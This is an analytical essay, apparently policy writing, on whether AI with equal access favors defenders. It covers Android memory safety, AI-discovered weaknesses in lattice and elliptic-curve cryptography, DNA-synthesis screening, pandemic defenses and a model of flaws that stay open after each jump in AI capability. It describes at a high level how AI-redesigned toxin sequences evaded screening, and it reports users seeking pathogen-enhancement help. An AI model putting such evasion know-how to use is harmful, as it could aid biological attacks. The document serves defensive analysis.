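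Google reduced the inflow of new flaws in Android by writing much of the new code in memory-safe languages, but left most of its old C and C++ code alone. Reported memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to Vander Stoep and Rebert in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). The old code became safer too, because people kept fixing it and stopped adding to it. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer such flaws per line than new code.

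Vander Stoep added in *Rust in Android* (2025) that Google's Rust code had about a thousand times fewer memory-safety flaws per line than its C and C++ code. Both articles describe searches made before Mythos Preview, which may since have found more flaws in the old code. That would raise the counts, but code in which the compiler rules out such flaws would still have an advantage.

Mozilla has also been moving toward Rust for years. Holley writes that it still can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust deals with only some classes of flaw, though very common ones. Defenders still depend on searching the old C++ for flaws.

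### Cryptography: proofs that rest on a belief

Cryptographers have published security proofs for decades, but most are conditional, so stronger AI might still threaten encryption. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that cryptographers can often prove that anyone who could break a scheme quickly could also quickly solve a certain problem in mathematics. But they haven't proved that the problem itself is hard.

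Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic, is an example. A computer picks a secret number *k*, adds a fixed point on a curve to itself *k* times and publishes the result. Computing the result is quick, but recovering *k* from it seems to be extremely slow. The best published method takes around 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve. Nobody has proved that there is no faster one. (An old method called the one-time pad needs no such belief, but its secret key must be as long as everything it encrypts, which makes it impractical for most uses.)

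A conditional proof can remain correct but offer less assurance as its condition loses support. In 2012, Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, a problem used in newer encryption methods, assuming that certain problems about ideal lattices are hard. In June 2026, a post on cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein's blog, cr.yp.to, argued that researchers had since weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation for security.

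Researchers began publicly testing such beliefs with AI in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes using Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use. For the smallest version of HAWK, the estimated work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the two larger versions remain impractical to attack and that the model worked on the result for about 60 hours.

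#### The lattice papers of November 2026

A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break elliptic curves and RSA, the other main system for exchanging keys and signing data. Standards bodies have therefore chosen *post-quantum* replacements, mostly based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and problems such as finding the grid point nearest a given position seem to be hard even for quantum computers. *Structured* lattices have an extra repeating pattern that makes encryption faster and keys smaller. *Unstructured* lattices lack this pattern, so they are less efficient but may be harder to break.

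On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An unreleased Claude model found the results, and the proofs were checked in Lean. One paper describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. A panel of outside cryptographers assessed the work in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

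The attack needs a quantum computer and works on some structured lattices. As the structured pieces get larger, the number of steps it takes grows more slowly than in earlier attacks. To illustrate with simplified formulas, suppose an older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, where *n* is the size of the pieces. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶. A *quasi-polynomial* attack might take *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, so the same doubling would raise the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Making *n* larger would then add much less security than defenders had believed.

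The panel estimates that, in practice, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two standards in question. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more pieces, so the slow growth doesn't apply to them directly. The panel thinks the attack will probably improve soon, but that nobody yet knows whether the improvements will bring it anywhere near practical use.

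The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US government's civilian encryption standards, reached a similar view. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to move to those standards much faster.

The results also gave cryptographers new reasons for confidence. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and no improved attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The panel regards this, together with the supporting proofs, as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are safe. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, finds even the attack reassuring, because it suggests that AI labs have been trying to break the new standards and that this was the best they could find.

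A better model can therefore increase confidence in a defense without changing it. Each failed attempt to break a system makes it a little more likely that the system is sound, and a failed attempt is stronger evidence when the attacker is more capable. But outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is unless they know how hard the lab tried. The panel asked AI labs to report which systems resisted attack, what the labs had tried and how much effort they had put into each.

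Failure by today's model is also only limited evidence that the next one will fail. The panel mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster than the old ones. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for decades to measure how hard certain problems are.

#### The unpublished findings

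A more serious disclosure came two days after the lattice papers, when the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement on December 2 that AI companies had told the government of discoveries that affect some of the encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum encryption, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice.

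Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said most people need not worry about their bank accounts, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

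The officials have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders are trying to infer them from hints. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, and concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure, since the NSA had already recommended the larger curve P-384 and long RSA keys before this. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier adds that a reliable source told him P-256, a very common 256-bit curve, had been broken. He warns that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice.

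In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

This challenges Holley's optimism more than any of the Firefox results do. Firefox is a large program that changes every week, so undiscovered flaws in it are unsurprising. The mathematics of common encryption is short, public and fixed, and some of the world's best mathematicians have spent decades looking for weaknesses in it. If they missed something that a model could find, then elite human researchers' failure to find flaws is poor evidence that none exist. Holley's claim was about software, however, and he could reply that cryptography depends on unproved assumptions in a way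 that most code does not.

#### Should the labs stop looking?

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA wanted this research to slow down and that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had reportedly told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

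That fear is the best argument for a pause. Not developing the method protects everybody if attackers would get it mainly by stealing it from an American lab. If they would find it themselves, a pause only means that defenders learn of the weakness later. The second case seems more likely, because two labs independently made such discoveries within months of each other. Nobody outside the labs knows whether they found the same weakness, but if they did, others with similar models could probably find it too.

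The joint statement did not announce a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards against misuse. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Schneier, responding to reports that OpenAI had told its researchers to avoid the subject, thought that avoiding it would help for only a few months, until open models caught up.

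The government may have gone further than a request. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography. The agency had also proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a first look at any findings. Soghoian, a privacy researcher, thinks such a ban is unwise and won't work. He also complains that cryptographers who know the details have to keep quiet, so everyone else has to plan an expensive upgrade based on rumors.

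#### Replacing encryption takes years

To fix a mathematical weakness, defenders have to replace the algorithm, rather than patch it, in every program and device that uses it. Both ends of a connection need the new algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own switch in several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain still asks organizations to move their most important systems by the end of 2030.

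Automatic updates help here as they do with ordinary flaws. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people with reputable, regularly updated devices will get it without doing anything. Hurst and the expert panel want organizations to build systems that let them swap algorithms quickly, since the new algorithms may also need to be replaced. The panel also recommends *hybrids*, which combine two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

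Even a fast switch to new encryption comes too late for some secrets, because it protects only messages sent after the switch. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption.

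## Does the argument hold in biology?

Biology is a hard test of the claim that equal access to AI favors defenders, because nobody can replace the human immune system, whereas engineers can replace weak encryption, even if it takes them years. The attackers are people who would use a toxin or a *pathogen*, such as a virus or bacterium that causes disease, as a weapon. The defenders include health agencies, hospitals, vaccine makers and laboratory suppliers.

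### From weakness to remedy

A flaw in Firefox is a mistake in code that Mozilla can change. The biological equivalent is a way for a pathogen to infect people. It usually depends on cells working normally, so doctors can't remove it. A vaccine is more like a filter that blocks one known attack than like a patch, because it prepares the immune system for one pathogen or a few related ones.

Looking for weaknesses is also riskier in biology than in software. When Anthropic's model searched OpenBSD, it could crash a test machine but do little other harm. To learn whether an altered virus would spread more easily, somebody might have to make the virus, and it could escape. A dangerous biological discovery also stays useful to attackers until a remedy exists, and developing one may take years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that researchers who study how much AI helps with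 weapons development might inadvertently violate the Biological Weapons Convention, so they often test AI on harmless substitute tasks instead.

Even after defenders identify a threat, most of the remaining steps are physical.

| Step | A flaw in Firefox | A new pathogen, with Covid-19 as the example |
|---|---|---|
| Find the problem | A model tests a private copy of the program | Doctors notice an unusual illness, or laboratories find the pathogen in samples |
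| Design a remedy | Hours or days | Two days for Moderna's vaccine, once the virus's genome was public |
| Test it | Days or weeks, on computers | Nine months of trials in people |
| Manufacture it | Copies cost almost nothing | Factories had to make billions of doses |
| Distribute it | Mostly automatic, within days or weeks | About another year to reach half the world's people |

AI mainly speeds up vaccine design, which was already quick. Moderna took about eleven months to go from the published coronavirus genome to US authorization in December 2020, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of that time. AI might also help companies choose better candidates for trials. Regulators could approve a vaccine-making method in advance, much as they let flu-vaccine makers update their product each year without large new trials. But a vaccine for an unfamiliar pathogen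 would probably still need testing in people, and factories would still have to make it. In a 2025 paper on biosecurity, the Hoover Institution says that a country without its own factories might have to rely on a hostile country for treatments.

Attackers face physical delays too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-generated protein designs often don't work as intended, so people have to test them in a laboratory. But attackers may need only one success, and they don't have to prove that their product is safe. They also don't have to make a dose for everyone, because a contagious pathogen makes its own copies.

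### A patch for DNA screening

Some defenses against biological attack are software, and the argument that equal access favors defenders has held up better for them. Scientists can order the DNA for a particular gene from companies that make it. Many of these companies use screening software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, such as those for toxins.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that open-source AI tools for designing proteins could defeat this check. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and different chains can fold into similar shapes. Working only on computers, Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to rewrite the sequence of a known toxin while trying to preserve its shape. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Existing screening tools could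 not reliably recognize the redesigned sequences. The researchers never made the toxins.

They handled the discovery like a zero-day, borrowing emergency procedures from computer security and working discreetly for ten months with DNA companies and makers of screening software. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the resulting update went to DNA companies around the world. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) then described the weakness and the repair in the journal *Science*. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97 percent of the redesigned sequences that computer measures had rated more likely to work.

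This is close to a test of equal access, because attackers could have used the same open-source design tools. The defenders appear to have found the weakness first, and they deployed a fix before publishing. They could also keep the sensitive data private, whereas Firefox's public fixes give attackers clues.

The repair has held up so far. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of four updated screening tools on short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two performed well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The paper also cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the updated screening.

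Screening DNA orders resembles a software patch less closely in who it protects. A Firefox update protects each person who installs it, even if nobody else does, whereas screening protects the public only if the companies that sell DNA use it. Screening was voluntary for decades, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes how US policy is now moving toward enforcement. Even universal screening would only make dangerous DNA harder to get, without making anyone less vulnerable to disease.

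The update may also lose its value as AI improves. Current tools recognize a dangerous sequence by its similarity to known ones. Wittmann and colleagues, who made the update, expect this to work less well as design tools get better, which would come close to reopening the gap they fixed. They want software that predicts what a protein does, but no such system is ready for use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also called predicting future designed proteins a significant challenge.

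### Defenses that work whatever the pathogen

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against developing specialized medicines for one type of pathogen after another, because there are too many possible pathogens for this to work against deliberate attacks. But it also points out that every pathogen aimed at people has to enter a human body, so defenders can try to block the ways in without knowing which pathogen is coming.

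*The four pillars*, a related proposal, combines protective equipment, safer buildings, early detection and rapid medical treatment, and describes the first three as future-proof. A respirator filters particles out of the air whatever genes they contain. Like a mathematical proof, it can keep working against a stronger attacker if its assumptions hold, including that it fits and that people wear it.

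No single physical measure is enough for every outbreak. RAND matches different defenses to three scenarios, all involving pathogens that spread through the air.

| Scenario | Why the outbreak is hard to stop | Physical defenses RAND analyzes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | It may spread before vaccines and treatments are ready | Respirators and equipment that cleans the air |
| Silent | Many people spread it before they have symptoms | Early detection that doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen |
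| Saturating | The pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment | Safe zones and protective equipment |

In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal and Bradshaw recommend *metagenomic sequencing* for early detection. It reads the genetic material in a sample without looking for a particular pathogen, while the usual PCR test finds only sequences its designers already know. Gopal and Bradshaw also want expert responders who can judge a warning and persuade people to act on it.

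#### Buterin's calculation

Vitalik Buterin relies on such measures in his reply to AI 2027, a scenario in which a hostile AI kills people with biological weapons. They are part of a broader program he calls d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which aims to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, without giving a central authority more power.

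A disease's contagiousness is measured by R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if countermeasures push that average below one. Buterin guesses that transmission could fall by a factor of 4 with better air, 3 with early warnings that lead infected people to isolate, and 1.5 with a simple boost to immune defenses in the airways. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says a reduction of that size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

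For measles, the outcome depends on where in the range the true figure lies. Its R0 is usually estimated at 12 to 18. Dividing by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, so an outbreak would shrink or at worst hold steady. Dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would keep spreading among people without immunity.

Coverage matters even more. Suppose each of the three measures works as well as Buterin hopes but reaches only half the situations in which people infect each other. If their gaps are independent, transmission falls by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18. That could stop a disease with an R0 of 2.5, but measles would still have a reproduction number between 4 and 6.

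Physical defenses too weak to stop an outbreak can still slow it, which makes up for some of the delay in testing and making vaccines. If 100 cases double every week, they become about 1.6 million in fourteen weeks. If cleaner air and respirators lengthen the doubling time to three weeks, they become about 2,500 in the same period.

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines how this could work in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day of scientists publishing its sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Most people do nothing special because filters and ventilation already protect them. About 60 percent follow simple precautions when a tester finds the virus, and the outbreak ends within two months. Updating the testers is as easy as updating a browser, but the scenario depends on people having bought them and fitted filters in their buildings before the virus appeared.

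#### Would anyone build them in time?

Buterin agrees that many of these measures are unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world, but replies that AI 2027 assumes a far more productive world. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. This is a fair answer to that scenario, but it is much weaker if AI becomes good at designing pathogens before it becomes good at construction.

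Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, think AI helps attackers faster than defenders because laboratory advice and design tools may improve as quickly as computing does, while physical defenses do not. They still consider the problem solvable if enough people work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that people will act in advance. In the discussion that Kokotajlo began, he observed that even Covid had not led to massive investment in fast, preventive defenses.

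Buterin's argument also requires that the attacker not control the authorities responsible for physical security, hack everyone's defenses at once or persuade people that they need no defense. The effectiveness of networked air sensors would therefore depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in software. Buterin does not address *mirror life*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

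He argues that even incomplete protection could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has much to lose, because its attack would have a good chance of at least partly failing. That risk would be less likely to deter a small group that would count a partial success as a victory.

### How much AI helps attackers so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, calls the evidence mixed. Earlier experiments found that AI gave people little or no advantage over internet access on tasks related to biological weapons, but those experiments were small and used models that are now well out of date. In a newer experiment, a model without safeguards helped people substantially. In another test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

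Newer assessments give more cause for concern. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April statement in which experts at the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. In October, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models were getting better at biology questions but still had difficulty completing the design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use routinely.

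*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The requests show that some people want this help, but not that it would have enabled them to carry out an attack.

Most of the other evidence comes from tests. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far these tests fall short of estimating actual risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that companies' results are hard to compare because their methods and baselines differ. Biology has no public record like Firefox's, where outsiders can count what successive models found and check how quickly defenders responded.

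### Which premises carry over

Premise 1, that both sides have equally capable AI, may be partly true whether or not anyone wants it. AI companies restrict the help their general models give with biology, but many specialized design tools are freely available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

Equal access is also harder to recommend in biology than in software. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* recommends giving defenders a head start by delaying attackers' access to the most dangerous capabilities while defenders prepare. Buterin is more favorable to spreading AI widely because he thinks defense is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, though he doesn't think making AI open source justifies speeding up its development.

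Premise 2, that defenders find weaknesses first, applies to safeguards such as DNA screening, which researchers can test safely on computers. It applies poorly to pathogens, because finding a new danger doesn't remove it and may help an attacker. Premise 3 fails for new vaccines, which are likely to arrive after an attack has begun. Air cleaning and stockpiled respirators avoid that delay if they are in place beforehand.

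Defenders as a group probably have far more money than attackers, as premise 4 requires, but little of it goes to some of the most useful defenses. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticizes rules that tie some US biodefense resources mainly to drugs and vaccines. No company is responsible for the air people breathe in the way Mozilla is responsible for Firefox, and a building owner who pays for filters gets only part of the benefit. Governments could pay instead, and RAND considers targeted investments in physical defenses feasible for a single country.

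Whether defensive gains last as AI improves (premise 5) depends on the type of defense. DNA screening needs repeated updates and eventually a new method, so it faces much the same objection as software repair. Protection from clean air and good respirators should last longer, because even a more advanced pathogen has to reach a person's body. The bigger uncertainty for those defenses is whether enough of them will be in place before an attack.

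## Does defense dominance need AI progress to level off?

Clean air and respirators should keep protecting people as AI improves, but software makers may have to find and fix flaws in their programs again after every large jump in AI capability. The plateau objection is that this cycle can end only when AI stops improving, so equal access can't lead to defense dominance before then. A plateau might well be enough to secure defenders' gains, but the objection holds only if nothing else would be enough.

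### The steps of the objection

Here, a flaw is *open* while attackers can exploit it on machines that don't have a fix. The objection has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI capability keeps jumping.
2. Each jump exposes serious flaws that earlier searches missed.
3. Under equal access, attackers get the new model on the same day as defenders.
4. Attackers need less time to exploit a flaw than defenders need to repair it.
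5. So some flaws are always open, and they will be until AI reaches a plateau.

AI capability kept jumping in 2026, but nobody knows how long that will last. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described several plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI began to accelerate AI research. Some acceleration has since begun. In September, Chris Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could do some research tasks that take skilled people several days.

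A shortage of computing power may also be further off than outsiders assumed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far below outside estimates. If better methods explain the gap, AI could keep improving for a while even if data centers stopped growing.

A jump in AI capability can expose many new flaws in one program and few in another. GPT-6 Cyber exploited at least 782 flaws in the Linux kernel that an earlier model had not, but curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, may have far fewer left to find. A reader's comment on the blog post *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) relays what curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote about a search of its code with Mythos Preview. It turned up one new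 vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. The project had already been using language models to check its code for months. The reader concluded that Mythos Preview was only a small step ahead of earlier models, but another reader replied that an attacker needs only one extra flaw.

How much slower repair is than attack depends on who does the repairing. Mosk cites research on flaws that attackers were already using, in which patches came a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 days after someone noticed the attack, so a minority must have taken far longer than the rest. These figures exclude the time users then took to install the patch.

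Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Defenders who finish their repairs before the next jump have open flaws only some of the time. Even when a flaw is open, an attack may fail because the company catches the intruder inside its network.

### A model of repeated jumps

A small model shows how much each premise matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any published study. It has five quantities:

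- *r* is the number of capability jumps a year.
- *M* is the number of new flaws that each jump exposes.
- *F* is the number of days defenders need, once they have the new model, to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed.
- *h* is the defenders' head start in days, which is zero under equal access.
- *A* is the number of days attackers need, once they have the model, to build an exploit.

Attackers can use a flaw from day *h* + *A* onward, and defenders close it on day *F*. It is therefore open for *F* − *h* − *A* days, or never open if that number is negative. Since *r* × *M* new flaws appear each year, the average number open at any time is

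*r* · *M* · max(0, *F* − *h* − *A*) / 365.

The same arithmetic applies to a hotel. If 1,200 guests arrive over a year and each stays 88 days, they fill about 289 rooms on an average night.

In the table, attackers always need two days to build an exploit.

| Situation | Jumps a year (*r*) | New flaws per jump (*M*) | Days to repair (*F*) | Head start in days (*h*) | Average number of open flaws |
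|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access, slow repair | 4 | 300 | 90 | 0 | 289 |
| Half as many jumps | 2 | 300 | 90 | 0 | 145 |
| Short head start | 4 | 300 | 90 | 30 | 191 |
| Long head start | 4 | 300 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Equal access, fast repair | 4 | 300 | 14 | 0 | 39 |
| Capability plateau | 0 | – | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| No flaws left to expose | 4 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, a plateau in AI progress is enough to bring the number of open flaws to zero, but it isn't necessary. The number also reaches zero if the flaws run out, if defenders can repair everything within two days, or if they get a long enough head start at every jump in AI capability. Halving the pace of AI progress only halves the number of open flaws. Shortening repairs by a day, giving defenders another day of head start, and delaying attackers by a day would each remove about three open flaws, until none are left.

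The averages don't show when flaws are open. If repair takes 90 days and a jump comes every 91 days, 300 flaws are open nearly all the time. If repair takes 14 days, 300 flaws are open for 12 days after each jump, and then none for about 79 days. So the claim that some flaws are always open holds only for slow defenders. Fast defenders are still in danger for those 12 days, and attackers know when to expect them because labs announce new models.

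Those 12 days are also a problem for anyone relying on several layers of protection, because a new model may expose flaws in two layers on the same day. Both layers would then be open together for 12 days out of 91, or 13 percent of the time. If each were open for 12 days at unrelated times, both would be open together only about 2 percent of the time.

The flaws can run out gradually. If the first jump exposed 300 flaws and each later jump exposed half as many as the one before, the ninth would expose about one. At four jumps a year, the ninth would come two years after the first. The second of OpenAI's two runs in 2026 found more flaws in Linux than the first, but two runs are too few to establish a trend.

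#### What the model leaves out

In the model, repair takes the same time however many flaws a jump exposes. This may be realistic for the richest defenders. Mosk found that the companies in Project Glasswing fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they were disclosing more than twice as many. But a team that can fix only two flaws a day will fall behind if 1,200 arrive each year. It can fix 730 of them, so its backlog grows by 470 a year, and each new flaw waits longer than the last.

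The model also uses the same repair time for every flaw. When times vary, the slow repairs matter most, because a flaw that stays open for a year adds as much to the average as 52 that stay open for a week. The formula gives 23 open flaws if *F* is the median of 9 days that Mosk cites, but about 105 if *F* is the mean of 34 days, which is closer to the truth. Some machines never get a fix. If defenders never repaired 1 percent of the flaws, the number left open would grow by 12 each year. A plateau would stop that growth but would not close any of those flaws.

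The most important fact the head-start rows omit is that patches give attackers information. Suppose defenders have a 90-day head start and publish their fixes on day 60, but users don't finish installing them until day 90. Attackers who can build an exploit from a fix in two days, using the older models they already have, could attack from day 62. On average, about 92 flaws would then be open, while the table shows none. To use the whole head start, defenders have to install fixes as they publish them or keep the fixes private until users can get them.

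Finally, the model counts open flaws rather than attacks. Attackers used only a small share of the flaws that the Glasswing companies disclosed before the launch, so 289 open flaws would not mean 289 break-ins. The model also leaves out the flaws that programmers add in new code.

### Head starts in place of a plateau

Defenders get a head start at each jump in capability if labs practice *staged release*. The lab first gives a new model to selected defenders, then to a wider group, and only later, if at all, to the public. According to Lehane, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman calls this head start a "defenders window". Early access is worth little to defenders who can't pay for vulnerability searches, so for Project Glasswing, Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

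#### Why capabilities spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed a related idea, the *adaptation buffer*, which is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in the best models and when it spreads to models that anyone can get. Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep such capabilities from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files and building safeguards into models.

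Toner's argument depends on two costs. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it, while the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls quickly. She writes that something that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, so the cost of that ability keeps falling, however expensive it was at first.

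She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent control of AI capabilities would similarly become more invasive and less effective over time.

Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown described the same pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes cheaper, more people can reach a given level of performance, which they call the *access effect*. The richest developers also benefit because the same money buys them a better model, which they call the *performance effect*. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the leading labs and spread later. This means defenders can get a head start at every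 jump in capability, provided that the leading labs are willing to help them and stay ahead long enough for defenders to make repairs.

#### How long is the lead?

Mythos Preview's lead varied by rival. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, and by May 13 Schneier had reported that GPT-5.5 had caught up at finding vulnerabilities. That puts the lead over GPT-5.5 at about five weeks, plus the weeks Anthropic's partners had the model before the announcement. In the illustration, a 36-day head start would leave 171 flaws open if repairs took 90 days.

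But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time, were still well behind on the US government's test of attack skills. The two results may not conflict, because the government test measured how well models build working exploits, and a rival can catch up at finding flaws sooner than at exploiting them. GPT-5.5 also has safeguards that should stop some attackers, though some may get around them.

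Open-weight models were further behind. Kimi K3 was far weaker than the best closed models in July, but by October Epoch AI's researchers had built complete attacks on Firefox with GLM 5.3, which came out in August. That suggests open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview by roughly four months for some kinds of attack, which would be long enough for 90-day repair. This is a rough guess because the two models did different tasks. GLM 5.3 could start from public fixes, but it had to get through browser defenses that Anthropic's Firefox test left out.

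Lehane expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to keep approaching today's frontier. Defenders therefore can't plan on any particular lag before these models catch up. The lag that matters is how long the first of them takes to catch up in the skill an attacker needs.

#### Making the buffer longer

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Labs and governments can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private for months before anyone releases an open equivalent. Researchers can also get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that defenders can start before the model exists. A hospital that knows in January that models will be able to attack its old devices in June can start moving those devices off the open network, even without a new model to find their flaws.

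Much of the work Toner recommends needs no AI. Operators of power grids and water systems need to learn what kinds of attack to expect and how to change their practices, and governments need plans for recovering from a major attack. She treats using the best model to defend against weaker ones as only one part of the preparation. She thinks it works to some extent in some cases, while some people argue that it always works.

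She also warns that the buffer could be too short, particularly if AI advances fast enough to bring several new threats within a few years. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no head start, because attackers would have had those models for months.

#### What happens to equal access

A defense that depends on head starts doesn't support the original argument, because equal access means there is no head start (*h* = 0). Staged release replaces the claim that defenders win when both sides have the same AI with the weaker claim that defenders win if attackers always get it later.

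A repeated head start is still very different from one actor keeping the best AI forever, because everyone eventually gets each capability, and attackers today have roughly what defenders had some months ago. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside researchers and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024, and independent researchers like them did not get Mythos Preview. The launch partners were all headquartered in the United States. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries but excluded Chinese and Russian firms. A firm without early access benefits from others' head start only if it uses software they have repaired. For its own software, it is in the same position as attackers until the model reaches everyone.

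### Slowing the jumps

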